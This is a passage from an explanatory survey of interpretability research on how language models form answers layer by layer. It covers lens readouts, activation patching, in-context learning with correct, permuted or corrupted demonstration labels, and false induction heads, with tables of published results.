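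The X also disappears when the model can copy the answer from the prompt. If the prompt states that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, "Warsaw" leads from layer 16 and "Poland" never leads. Removing 24 of BLOOM's MLP blocks lowered its accuracy on colour questions by 17 points when it could copy the answer, but by 73 points when it had to capitalise the answer. Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, in which each query has one answer and each answer belongs to one query. The X is thus typical of one kind of recall, and its absence from a correct run is not suspicious.

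### Separable before readable

Classification gives a different profile because the model must choose one of a few labels. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* why the label appears late in a lens readout even when the model has distinguished the classes much earlier.

Suppose a model's vectors have only two numbers, and after some layer every positive review has the vector (3, 0) and every negative one (−3, 0). The first number separates the two groups. But suppose the unembedding column for the word "positive" is (0, 1) and the one for "negative" is (0, −1). The lens takes the dot product of each vector with each column, so both words get a logit of 0 for every review. If the next layer copies the first number into the second, the vectors become (3, 3) and (−3, −3), and "positive" gets a logit of 3 on the positive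 reviews and −3 on the negative ones. The copying adds no information about the reviews, but it makes the information already in the vectors show up in the lens's logits.

Yang and colleagues call the first property separability and the second alignment. For two classes, let $S(u)$ be the share of queries that fall on the correct side when a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction $u$ divides the vectors. Then

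$$\text{lens accuracy} \le S^* = \max_{\|u\|=1} S(u)$$

The two sides are equal if one of the two labels scores higher than every other word in the vocabulary on every query, and the direction that best separates the classes matches the difference between the labels' unembedding columns. Since nobody can try every direction, a logistic classifier (a probe), trained on some queries and tested on the rest, provided an estimate of separability.

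The experiments covered seven models and six datasets, usually with eight demonstrations. In Llama2-70B, separability rose quickly in the early layers, and alignment rose sharply only after separability had levelled off. Without demonstrations, separability was nearly as high, but accuracy was about 80 points lower. The model already separated the classes, and the demonstrations mainly linked them to the right words. Part of the 80-point difference must come from learning which words to use, because an answer counted as correct only if the label scored higher than everything else in the vocabulary.

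The change can be abrupt. Yang and colleagues decoded the main directions in which the queries' vectors differed on SST-2, a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative. The decoded words were unrelated at layer 20, but "negative" ranked second at layer 21. Other information in the vectors still obscured the label. Keeping only the ten strongest directions of variation raised lens accuracy by more than 10 points, especially in the layers just after the transition.

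To find out which attention heads matter, they disabled a tenth of them at a time:

| Heads disabled in Llama2-70B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.6% |
| Random heads | 79.1% |
| Heads that attend to the previous token | 33.1% |
| Induction heads | 2.5% |

Disabling the previous-token heads made the classes much less separable. Disabling induction heads destroyed alignment but left separability largely intact. This seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads matter little for few-shot accuracy. However, Yin and Steinhardt did not disable the heads that also carry function vectors, while Yang and colleagues chose heads by attention pattern alone. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that induction heads copy the label words from the demonstrations, and that their outputs work as task vectors.

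When the labels were replaced with symbols such as @ and #, the classes still separated first, but alignment rose much less and accuracy fell. The model can therefore fail in this setting even when the information needed to choose correctly is present from the early layers on.

In the last few layers of these largely successful runs, lens accuracy dropped slightly as the layers removed some label-related material and brought back unrelated words. A small late dip is therefore normal, at least in these models, which matters when judging collapse.

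### One plus one is three

In the tasks discussed so far, the late layers confirm an answer the model has already reached. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studies a task in which the late layers have to change that answer. The prompt contains false arithmetic, "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", and the correct continuation is 7. A model that relies on its training will answer 6.

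This is in-context generalisation in the strict sense, since the rule is unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data. In the main evaluation, which used numbers up to 999, Ye and colleagues also made sure that no demonstration had the same answer as the query. All six models they tested improved with more demonstrations. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, were nearly perfect with eight.

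They used Gemma-2 9B, which has 42 layers, and restricted the task to numbers from 0 to 9. The model was right 33% of the time with 4 demonstrations and 86% of the time with 16. They applied the plain lens to 100 prompts with 16 demonstrations and recorded the logits of the ordinary sum (6) and the shifted sum (7) at every layer. Then they did the same for prompts that taught ordinary addition.

The two sets of curves began to diverge notably after layer 25, which makes it the critical layer of this comparison. The logit difference between 6 and 7 then dropped sharply after layer 38, but only on the off-by-one prompts. The model seems to work out the ordinary sum first and add one at the very end. (How early the sum itself exists is less certain, because probes and lenses can disagree about addition.)

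The late fall of the token 6 is how the model gets the task right here, though it would look like a typical late-layer collapse if 6 had been marked as the correct token. A similar late change can happen when demonstrations carry false labels, but in that case a false answer replaces a true one.

Ye and colleagues traced the change with path patching, a form of activation patching that sends the replacement state only along a chosen route to a later component. They propose the following steps.

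At the "=" in "1+1=3", the model has prepared to predict 2, but the next token is 3. At the 3, attention heads in layers 29 to 38 read from the "=" and store the mismatch. At the last "=" of the prompt, six other heads, in layers 25 to 39, attend to the answers in the demonstrations, retrieve the stored mismatches and add the "+1" to the residual stream. Ye and colleagues call this function induction because it resembles an induction head but transfers an operation instead of a token.

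They tested the six heads by replacing their outputs with those from an ordinary-addition prompt. Accuracy on the off-by-one task fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads changed little. When they added the heads' outputs to a prompt unrelated to addition, "2=2, 3=", the model shifted from 3 towards 4. No single head produced the full effect. With an input $x$, one head in layer 39 promoted $x+1$, one in layer 32 promoted all digits above $x$, and one in layer 24, with a weaker effect on the task, suppressed $x$. Together, these heads weaken the 6 and strengthen the 7.

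The new answer wins by a small margin. In one evaluation by Ye and colleagues, the ordinary sum led by an average of 7.17 logits when the prompt's examples followed ordinary addition, and trailed by only 1.26 (odds of about 3.5 to 1) when they followed the false rule. On the simple test prompt, the combined output of four heads in the model's last two layers favoured $x$ over $x+1$, so late layers can work against the correct answer even on a task that the model usually gets right. Ye and colleagues don't know why these heads exist.

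This account is incomplete, since the identified heads recover 78.4% of the effect and the analysis left the MLP blocks mostly unexamined. In a separate check, Gemma-2 9B was more accurate when the right answer had already appeared in a demonstration, which suggests that it copies the answer when a demonstration contains it.

Three other models have similar heads, in layers 23 to 26 of 32 in Llama-3 8B and in the last two or three layers of Mistral 7B and Llama-2 7B. In Llama-2, the heads' combined effect was closer to adding two than adding one, which fits its accuracy of 6%. In Gemma, the same six heads also helped with tasks that involve no sums, such as answering multiple-choice questions with the letter after the correct one. Disabling the heads lowered accuracy on those questions but not to zero, so other components must contribute.

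### The operation before the numbers

A similar order appears in word problems given without demonstrations. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, had models answer problems of one or two steps with no written working. If someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more, the model has to infer that "buys" calls for addition, and then add.

In an analysis of Llama-3 8B at the final position, tokens for the operation, such as "+" and "add", grew stronger around layers 13 and 14. Tokens for the two numbers appeared at layers 15 and 16. From layer 18, the MLP blocks strengthened the token for the result.

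Activation patching supported this order. Cheng and colleagues paired problems that had the same numbers but different verbs, such as "buys" and "eats", and moved states from one run into the other. The operation began to transfer at about layer 13. They also inserted a state from a problem written with letters, where the solution was $x-y$, into a problem about 5 and 3. The model then answered 2 instead of 8.

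A model can find the right operation and still calculate the result incorrectly. A layer-by-layer profile of the final number alone would show that the correct answer never rose, but not which step failed. When Cheng and colleagues tested the two skills separately, the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models were better at setting up the expression than at calculating it. Writing out the steps improved calculation by 58.7 points on average, but improved the models' ability to set up expressions with letters by only 6.7.

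### Early guesses and late choices

Before any of these steps, the lens usually ranks a common word first. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) applied the tuned lens to four models as they continued Wikipedia passages, again without demonstrations. In Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time after the first layer, and about a third of the time at the last layer.

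About 80% of the frequent tokens that ranked first after the first layer no longer did by the final layer, and the same was true of nearly all the rarer ones. Gupta and colleagues describe this as guessing first and refining later. When the model has little context to use, a common word is the guess most likely to be right.

Part of this may come from the tuned lens, which adds a constant at each layer that favours common words whatever the prompt. Gupta and colleagues tested the lens and maintain that the guesses reflect what the early layers contain. Either way, ranking first in an early layer is weak evidence that the answer has formed there.

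They also tested in-context learning on four classification and multiple-choice tasks, with four demonstrations each. The valid options rose to the top of the vocabulary ranking in the first half of the layers, and the model chose between them later. On multiple-choice exam questions, the leading option in Pythia-6.9B kept changing. On film reviews, "positive" led on average until the last layer. So for many layers before the model decided, the correct answer would lead on positive reviews and trail on negative ones.

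To check this division without the lens, Gupta and colleagues took the state at the final position while a model was labelling a film review and inserted it while the model was answering an exam question. When they inserted it in an early layer, the model still answered with A, B, C or D. When they inserted it in a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative". The switch came at about the depth the tuned lens indicated. This confirms when the model fixes the set of possible answers, but not when it picks the right one.

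Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, argue that the choice happens at one particular layer. They gave four instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions without demonstrations, 100 from each of four datasets, and used the plain lens to rank the four option letters against each other. They define the hard decision layer as the one at which the average rank of the model's eventual choice improves most. The results for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, were:

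| Model | Decision layer | Accuracy before it | Accuracy once reached | Accuracy at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

In Qwen, layer 25 can fairly be called the point of decision, because accuracy jumps from chance to its final level there on all four datasets. The other models fit this description less well. Llama's accuracy rises another 17 points after its supposed decision layer, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder dataset, the answer it eventually chose still had an average rank of about 2 at that layer. The label format also matters. With roman numerals as labels, Qwen's accuracy on science questions was only 57% at layer 25 and rose to 77% by the final layer.

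The method always returns a decision layer, even when the whole rise is gradual, because some layer must show the largest improvement. It also tracks the model's final answer, whether right or wrong, so the layer it identifies may be where the model commits to a wrong answer. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 41% to 32% after the decision layer, but with 100 questions this is a difference of only nine answers.

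### Do harder problems take more layers?

If later layers help compute the answer, harder problems might need more of them. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested this with family stories in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* Each story gives a chain of 2 to 10 relations, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and the model has to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The answer is always one of 14 single tokens, and the prompt contains no solved examples.

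In every model, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, words for relations became readable with the plain lens roughly two thirds of the way through the layers. In most of the smaller models, the answers to easy and hard stories rose at the same layer. In several larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning version of Phi-4, the answer to a short chain began to rise several layers before the answer to a long one.

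Patching showed that, with longer chains, the models started to pass information from the relation words to later positions at an earlier layer. Information also reached the final position earlier, but not when Curth and colleagues used more varied relations.

They then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. When they updated every weight, the models used depth more adaptively, with harder stories taking visibly more layers, but lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. When they made only small changes to the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and handled longer chains, and the answer appeared at about the same depth for easy and hard stories.

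*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) and *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) had earlier found no sign that models use more depth on harder problems. Curth and colleagues suggest that these papers missed the effect because they averaged over all the tokens of long answers and defined difficulty more loosely. This is plausible, but Curth and colleagues call their own evidence from ordinary pretrained models limited.

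On family stories with chains of 10 relations, the accuracy of the reasoning version of Phi-4 also fell late, from up to 50% in the middle layers to 10% at the last layer, where the top token was often a row of underscores. Curth and colleagues suspect the prompt format was the cause, because the model's later training used a particular chat layout and they gave it bare text. If they are right, the model computed the relation and then ranked a fill-in blank above it. The total probability of the relation words also dipped in the final layers of almost all the other models.

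Estimates of when the answer forms range widely. Llama-3.1-8B shifts most towards a multiple-choice letter at 56% of its depth and Granite at 80%, while Gemma-2 9B corrects its sum in the last three of 42 layers. Some of this variation comes from measurement, because the studies used different lenses and compared the answer with different sets of tokens. But the tasks also differ, and a letter, a capital and a counterfactual sum probably don't all take the same number of layers. A fall in the correct answer's logit or rank after 80% of the depth could therefore come long after the answer has formed in one model, but in the middle of the calculation in another.

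### What a rising curve leaves open

None of these profiles alone shows how the model obtained the answer. "Warsaw" rises because the model recalls a fact. When "8" rises at layer 18 of Llama-3 8B, the model may be adding 5 and 3 or recalling a sum that appeared thousands of times in its training data, and both would produce the same smooth curve.

A model may use the wrong rule to reach a correct answer, even one it can't have memorised. Ye and colleagues gave Gemma-2 9B 32 examples of addition in base 8, where 52 + 17 is 71 rather than the ordinary 69. In their two-digit problems, the correct answer is the ordinary sum, plus 2 if the last digits add up to 8 or more. A model could therefore get 71 by working in base 8 or by adding 2 to the ordinary sum. In either case, 71 could overtake 69 in the late layers.

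Gemma's errors show that it used a shortcut. When a problem needed a correction, the model failed to make it properly more than 80% of the time, and it also made a correction in 7% of the problems that needed none. With the six function-induction heads disabled, it gave the ordinary sum on every problem. Gemma had apparently learned to "add 2" from the demonstrations, but not when to do it.

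## Experiments that change only the demonstrations

A rising curve doesn't show how much of the answer comes from the demonstrations, so researchers keep the query the same, change only the demonstrations and compare the profiles. Any difference must come from the demonstrations, which makes this the most direct layer-by-layer evidence on in-context learning. One of the experiments below produced the best-known case of late-layer collapse.

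### Wrong labels on fourteen datasets

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied what happens inside a model when its demonstrations are wrong. They suspected that the model finds the right answer but then gives a wrong one because it imitates the prompt. They tested 11 models, with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, on 14 text classification datasets. The tasks included judging sentiment, detecting hate speech, recognising paraphrases and sorting news by topic.

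Their prompts had up to 40 demonstrations, labelled in one of four ways. Correct labels served as the baseline. Permuted labels swapped the class names consistently, so every positive film review was labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". Random labels followed no pattern. In the half-correct prompts, half of the labels were correct and half were permuted.

Models often favour one label whatever the input, so Halawi and colleagues used calibrated accuracy. In a two-class task, an answer counts as correct if the right label has a higher probability than its own median over the dataset. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 on every input, with a median of 0.75. Without calibration, it would appear to answer "True" every time, but calibrated accuracy counts a true statement as correct at 0.8 and wrong at 0.7. For $k$ classes, the threshold is the $(k-1)/k$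 quantile. The method assumes the classes are about equally common.

With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's final accuracy was 28 points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones, 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower with half-correct labels. A model might lose accuracy under permuted labels because it adopts them or because its answers become random. Tasks with more than two classes can separate these explanations, since only one of the wrong labels is the permuted one. GPT-J chose the permuted label about twice as often with 40 demonstrations as it did at the start, so it was at least partly adopting the pattern.

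### Overthinking and critical layers

Halawi and colleagues then used the plain lens to measure accuracy after every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and permuted labels. After that, it kept rising with correct labels but fell with permuted ones. They called the layers where the two accuracies diverge critical layers, and located them by finding where the gap first reached half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. They diverged at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2 7B.

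They call the late drop in accuracy overthinking, because the model would have done better if it had stopped earlier. To measure the effect, they set the contributions of the late layers to zero, then those of only the attention heads or only the MLP blocks in those layers. The table gives average calibrated accuracy, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| | GPT-J | GPT2-XL | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|---|
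| Layers left intact | first 16 of 28 | first 30 of 48 | first 32 of 44 |
| Permuted labels, full model | 37.4% | 42.0% | 45.2% |
| Permuted labels, no late layers | 47.7% | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| Permuted labels, no late attention heads | 47.6% | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| Permuted labels, no late MLP blocks | 38.0% | 42.9% | 44.8% |
| Correct labels, full model | 65.5% | 54.2% | 61.7% |
| Correct labels, no late layers | 64.0% | 53.7% | 62.2% |

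Removing GPT-J's late layers raised its accuracy by 10 points under permuted labels and lowered it by only 1.5 points under correct ones. Removing only the late attention heads had almost the same effect, while removing the late MLP blocks had very little. This makes sense if the demonstrations cause the loss in accuracy, since only attention can bring in information from them. But GPT-J is by far the strongest case. In GPT-NeoX, the gain from stopping at an earlier layer was smaller than the standard error.

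In GPT-J, much of the accuracy loss from permuted labels had already occurred by layer 16, where accuracy was 64.0% with correct labels and 47.7% with permuted ones. This 16-point gap eventually grew to 28 points. Stopping at layer 16 prevents the later drop in accuracy but leaves the 16-point gap.

Other models show the pattern too, though not on every dataset. In Llama-2 7B, the reading at layer 19 beat the final output on all 14 datasets. In each of the four Pythia models, the early layer that Halawi and colleagues picked beat the final output on 11 or 12 of 16 tasks, two of them toy tasks. The prompt format also mattered. On SST-2, a film review dataset, accuracy under permuted labels rose and then fell with ten of 15 formats. It did not do so with four others, and with the remaining format the model did badly even when the labels were correct.

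An early layer can also be more accurate than the final output without containing the right answer. If a model follows permuted labels perfectly on a two-class task, its final accuracy is 0%, while random readings from an early layer would average 50%. It is therefore more useful to compare early layers with chance. On SST-2, GPT-J's early readings did exceed chance under permuted labels.

### False induction heads

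Because the late attention heads seemed responsible, Halawi and colleagues looked for individual heads that copy wrong labels. They define a false induction head as one that attends mainly to the labels in the demonstrations, especially those that follow inputs of the same class as the query, and raises the logits of the labels it attends to. Given the query "beet", such a head would attend to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", which are all "sport", and raise the logit of "sport".

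A single score captures the two conditions on attention. For a head $h$, a query $x$ and demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$ with $C$ possible labels, it is

$$\mathrm{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\,\text{same class}} \mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{i:\,\text{other class}} \mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i)$$

where $\mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ is the attention that the head pays to label $y_i$ when it processes the query. Suppose there are three classes. A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on labels from the query's class and 0.2 on the other labels scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that puts 0.3 on the labels of each class scores 0.3 − 0.6/2 = 0, because it ignores the class of the query.

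Halawi and colleagues computed the scores on a toy task, sorting objects into animals, plants and sports, with incorrect labels in the prompt. The scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers. They then zeroed the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads, on the 14 real datasets. The accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels shrank by 38.9% on average, while accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely helped. The same five heads accounted for about 31% of the gap with random labels and 15% with half-correct labels.

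Halawi and colleagues tested whether these heads promote wrong labels by applying the lens to each head's output separately. On the toy task, the five heads raised the permuted label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. For sets of five random heads, the average difference was −0.04.

This is good causal evidence that a few heads contribute to overthinking across many tasks, since Halawi and colleagues chose them using one task and tested them on others. But about 60% of the gap remained. Zeroing a head can also give later layers an unusual input, which may lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to copying.

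Induction heads may do something less selective in newer models. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) scored the attention heads of Llama-3 8B and other models on how strongly each head's output points towards the set of labels as a whole, and on how much it favours the correct label over the rest. The top tenth of induction heads ranked, on average, around the top fifth on the first score but around the middle on the second. According to Yang and colleagues, induction heads mainly give the model information about which labels are available, which could explain why some researchers found that they help and others that they mislead.

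That explanation doesn't fully account for the five heads in GPT-J. Halawi and colleagues selected them for their attention to same-class examples, and a head that raised all labels equally would have shown a logit difference of 0, not 6.5.

### Eight demonstrations with the same label

A simpler kind of misleading prompt repeats one label. In the main task of *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026), the model reads descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" and answers "dog" or "cat". In the misleading condition, all eight demonstrations have the label "cat" and the query describes a dog. The control prompt contains a balanced mix of both labels. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0% and 12% in the misleading condition and between 51% and 86% in the control. Liu calls this failure "fixation".

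Liu then tracked accuracy across the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B with the plain lens. At layers 9 to 11, it was close to 100% in both conditions. It then dropped to 0% by layer 14 with the misleading prompts, and to 49% in the control. Liu concludes that the model encodes the correct answer in its middle layers and then overrides it.

The drop in control accuracy weakens this conclusion. The control prompts contain no misleading pattern, yet the model still loses about half its accuracy on them and ends at about 50%, which is chance level. Misleading labels can therefore explain only the difference between the conditions, which is 49 of the 100 points the model loses under the misleading prompts.

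The model also may not have recognised the dogs at layers 9 to 11. Liu counts an answer as correct when "dog" is more probable than "cat", and includes only queries that describe dogs. If a middle layer favoured "dog" whatever the description, it would score 100% without using the query. The plain lens can produce such a constant preference. Liu points out that any bias of the lens would affect both conditions equally. This keeps the comparison between the conditions fair, but it doesn't explain why both reach 100%.

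Liu also reversed the test, giving eight "dog" labels and a query about a cat, and found the same collapse in the final output of several Pythia models. Settling the doubt about the middle layers would require the lens readings for cat queries at layers 9 to 11, or the kind of calibration Halawi and colleagues used.

Activation patching gives Liu's account some support that doesn't depend on the lens. In Pythia-1B, Liu took the attention outputs at the final position in layers 7, 10 and 11 of a control run and inserted them into a misleading run with the same query. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 in the control, which Liu reports as recovering 98.4% of the gap. Of the 560 possible sets of three layers, only one did better, and the average set recovered 18%. In Llama-3.2-1B the effect was spread across more layers, and the best five recovered 89%.

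This shows where the labels take effect, but not that an earlier layer had already found the answer. The inserted outputs come from a prompt that includes the label "dog", so they may carry a bias toward that word from the demonstrations. They also restore performance only to the control's level, which is poor.

Removing heads gave a less clear result in Pythia-1B than in GPT-J. Inserting control outputs into four of Pythia-1B's 128 heads recovered 87.6% of the gap, but when Liu zeroed the heads that most strongly promoted "cat", the fixation remained and accuracy in the control fell. Other heads apparently produce the same effect when these are missing, so changing a few heads can restore an answer even if they are not the only cause of its loss.

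Liu doubts that false induction heads can explain fixation, because fixation also occurs when there is no single label to copy. In one version, each demonstration had one of five nonsense labels ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" or "orb"). Four models gave these five words a total probability of 42% to 67%, and "dog" less than 0.2%. But heads could still produce this result by copying from several demonstrations at once. Neither "dog" nor "cat" was a likely answer in this version, so a profile of only those two words would have missed the nonsense labels.

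### One wrong example among several

In the film reviews and the animal descriptions, the true answer comes from training and the demonstrations support a different one. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) uses tasks that models can't do without demonstrations. In one task, the prompt contains lines such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and "3 ? 5 = 8", and the model has to infer that the question mark means addition before it answers "6 ? 3". In the other, the model has to learn what invented words mean.

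Jiao and colleagues then corrupted one demonstration, for example by placing "7 ? 2 = 5", which follows subtraction, among several additions. The correct rule is the one most demonstrations follow, so the right answer no longer depends on a conflict between the prompt and what the model learned in training.

A single corrupted demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58 points, even though the prompts had up to seven correct demonstrations for each corrupted one. When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one in the arithmetic task, Qwen3-4B applied the corrupted operation 81% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 71% of the time. These percentages are less striking than they look because the task has only three operations, so a model that picked a wrong one at random would pick the corrupted one half the time.

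For the lens readings, Jiao and colleagues asked which operation the question mark stands for, instead of asking for the result, so that they could follow the words for the two rules. Both rules had almost no probability until the late layers. The table gives average probabilities at four points after that.

| Point in the late layers | True rule, clean prompt | True rule, one corrupted example | Corrupted rule, one corrupted example |
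|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules start to appear | 0.085 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| True rule at its highest | 0.624 | 0.517 | 0.297 |
| Dip near the end | 0.230 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Last layer | 0.532 | 0.393 | 0.221 |

The true rule keeps its lead over the corrupted rule here. The two start out equally probable, but the true rule is about 1.7 times as probable at its peak and 1.8 times as probable at the last layer. Between those points, its probability falls from 0.517 to 0.051. The corrupted rule's probability falls at the same time, and the true rule's also dips when the prompt is clean, so tracking only the true rule would make the fall look like a collapse.

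The corrupted rule could still overtake the true one in a minority of runs without this being visible in an average. The profiles and the errors were also measured under different conditions. Jiao and colleagues let the models write out their reasoning first when measuring accuracy, but with the lens prompt the models had to give the operation straight away. The table therefore can't show how a particular wrong answer came about.

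Jiao and colleagues propose that the model encodes both rules in its early and middle layers and resolves the conflict between them in its late ones. For the early stage, they found signs of both rules using probes trained to detect whether a rule occurs anywhere in the demonstrations. Detecting the corrupted rule this way shows that the model encoded the odd example, but not necessarily that it treated the rule as a possible basis for its answer.

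They also looked for the attention heads behind each stage. The heads they call vulnerability heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, attend strongly to the demonstration at a certain position, and their output changes sharply when that demonstration is corrupted. Susceptible heads, mostly in the late layers, are those whose direct contribution to the logits shifts most from the true rule to the corrupted one.

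Removing either vulnerability heads or susceptible heads improved accuracy under corruption. The largest relative improvement was 11.1%, in Llama-3.2-3B after removing eight vulnerability heads. Removing five susceptible heads from Qwen3-0.6B gave 10.3%. Llama-3.1-8B improved by at most 4.6% and Qwen3-4B by at most 1.9%. Removing random heads made every model slightly worse. The vulnerability and susceptible heads therefore contribute to the errors, but in the larger models they account for little of the accuracy lost to corruption.

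### Which answer is correct?

Suppose a prompt labels every positive film review "negative" and every negative one "positive", then asks for the label of a new positive review. The right answer is "positive" by the meaning of the words, but "negative" by the rule in the demonstrations. If "negative" overtakes "positive" in the late layers, the model has lost the true answer, but it has also generalised in context by applying an unusual rule to a new case. The same kind of late change makes a model succeed at off-by-one addition.

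The objection to calling this overthinking is that Halawi and colleagues chose which token to call correct, and the opposite choice would make the same collapse count as a success. The right choice can't be determined from the logits, because it depends on whether the person who wrote the prompt meant to define a new labelling or made a mistake.

Halawi and colleagues also tested whether the model simply learns new names for the classes, regardless of whether the labels are false, by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on SST-2. If the model were only learning new names, the layer-by-layer accuracy should look the same with both sets of labels. Under incorrect demonstrations, however, the early layers were better than chance with the real words but not with the letters. The early layers' above-chance accuracy therefore depends on what the label words mean. This is evidence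 of two competing influences, although it comes from one dataset and doesn't show that the late influence is an error.

Halawi and colleagues' results with random labels are better evidence against this objection. Random labels follow no rule, so a loss of accuracy in the late layers is much harder to describe as successful learning. Accuracy still fell late in this condition, though less than with permuted labels, and removing the five heads closed part of the gap.

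When labels are permuted, we need to track the tokens for both the true label and the swapped one. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, swaps the labels in eight classification tasks and measures how often a model's final answer matches each. The paper also defines a "semantic override rate" as the share of answers that match both. This rate is always zero because a swapped label always differs from the true one, but Krishna Kumar treats the zero as evidence that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot override the meanings of labels.

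Measuring the true and swapped labels separately is more informative. On SST-2 with eight swapped demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true label 47.4% of the time and the swapped label 52.6%, so it did not reliably follow either the meanings of the words or the new rule. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted into four topics, it gave the true label 43.9% of the time and the swapped label 20.8%. More than a third of its answers matched neither. Much of the drop in accuracy therefore came from answers naming other topics, but a profile of the true label alone would show only a large fall, which could suggest that the model had switched to the demonstrated rule.

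Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, turn the two influences into numbers. They give a model twelve demonstrations with ordinary labels, such as "animal" and "food", and then the same prompt with the two words exchanged. For each prompt, the margin $m$ is the log-probability of the label that the demonstrations call for, minus that of the other label. Let $R$ be the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and $P$ the part that follows the meaning of the words. With ordinary labels the two parts work together, and with exchanged labels they oppose each other:

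$$m_{\text{ordinary}} = R + P, \qquad m_{\text{exchanged}} = R - P$$

Half the sum of the two margins therefore gives $R$, and half the difference gives $P$. The results for four Qwen3 models, using natural logarithms, were:

| Parameters | Margin, ordinary labels | Margin, exchanged labels | $R$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
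| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

When the labels are swapped, the smallest model is undecided because the two influences cancel out. The largest model has a margin of 1.05, so it gives the demonstrated label nearly three times the probability of the true one. It therefore does worst when scored against the true labels and best when scored against the demonstrated rule. The split between the two influences assumes that each has the same strength in both prompts, and it describes only the final output, not every layer.

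Gao and Gao also removed parts of the models to find the source of these influences. They conclude that the meaning of the label words enters through the late layers, where the heads that attend to the demonstrations have to outweigh it. If so, both the true answer and the imitated one can gain support near the end, so they can't be assigned separately to the middle and late layers.

This bears on Halawi and colleagues' suspicion that the model has the right answer internally but outputs the wrong one. Their evidence for imitation is strong, at least in GPT-J, where a few heads that copy false labels cause a measurable part of the error. The evidence that the model already had the right answer is weaker. GPT-J's middle layers carry some information about the true label, but much less reliably when the demonstration labels are permuted than when they are correct. In Llama-3.2-1B, the apparent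 signal for the right answer could be a constant bias toward "dog". And when Jiao and colleagues tested models on a rule that could only have been learned from the prompt, the true rule on average kept its lead through the last layer.

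## Right and wrong answers to the same task compared

Models also make mistakes on prompts that contain no false labels. To study these errors, researchers run a model on many unmodified prompts and group the runs by outcome. For example, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) uses 144 cases that involve a hazard, of which Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 and missed 79. It compares how high words such as "emergency" and "ambulance" rank in the two groups at each of the model's 28 layers.

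A correct answer can lose in four ways. Suppose a 32-layer model gets the capitals prompt wrong. The rank of "Lima" might then follow any of these invented profiles:

| Failure | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 28 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never rises | 9,000 | 8,000 | 8,500 | 7,000 |
| Rises but never leads | 9,000 | 40 | 4 | 3 |
| Rises too late | 9,000 | 8,000 | 600 | 5 |
| Leads and then loses | 9,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

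A correct answer that rises too late also never ranks first, but its rank is still improving quickly at the last layer, for instance because the model finished an earlier step late.

Balogh's counts for GPT-2 Small on ordinary text, without demonstrations, give a rough estimate of how many errors occur after the correct token has led at an earlier layer. The correct token gained and then lost the top rank for about 8% of tokens, and the model's final top token was wrong for 61%, so late-layer collapse can explain at most about 13% of the model's errors. The share could be different on tasks with one agreed answer, since ordinary text often has several reasonable next words.

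### The answer never rises

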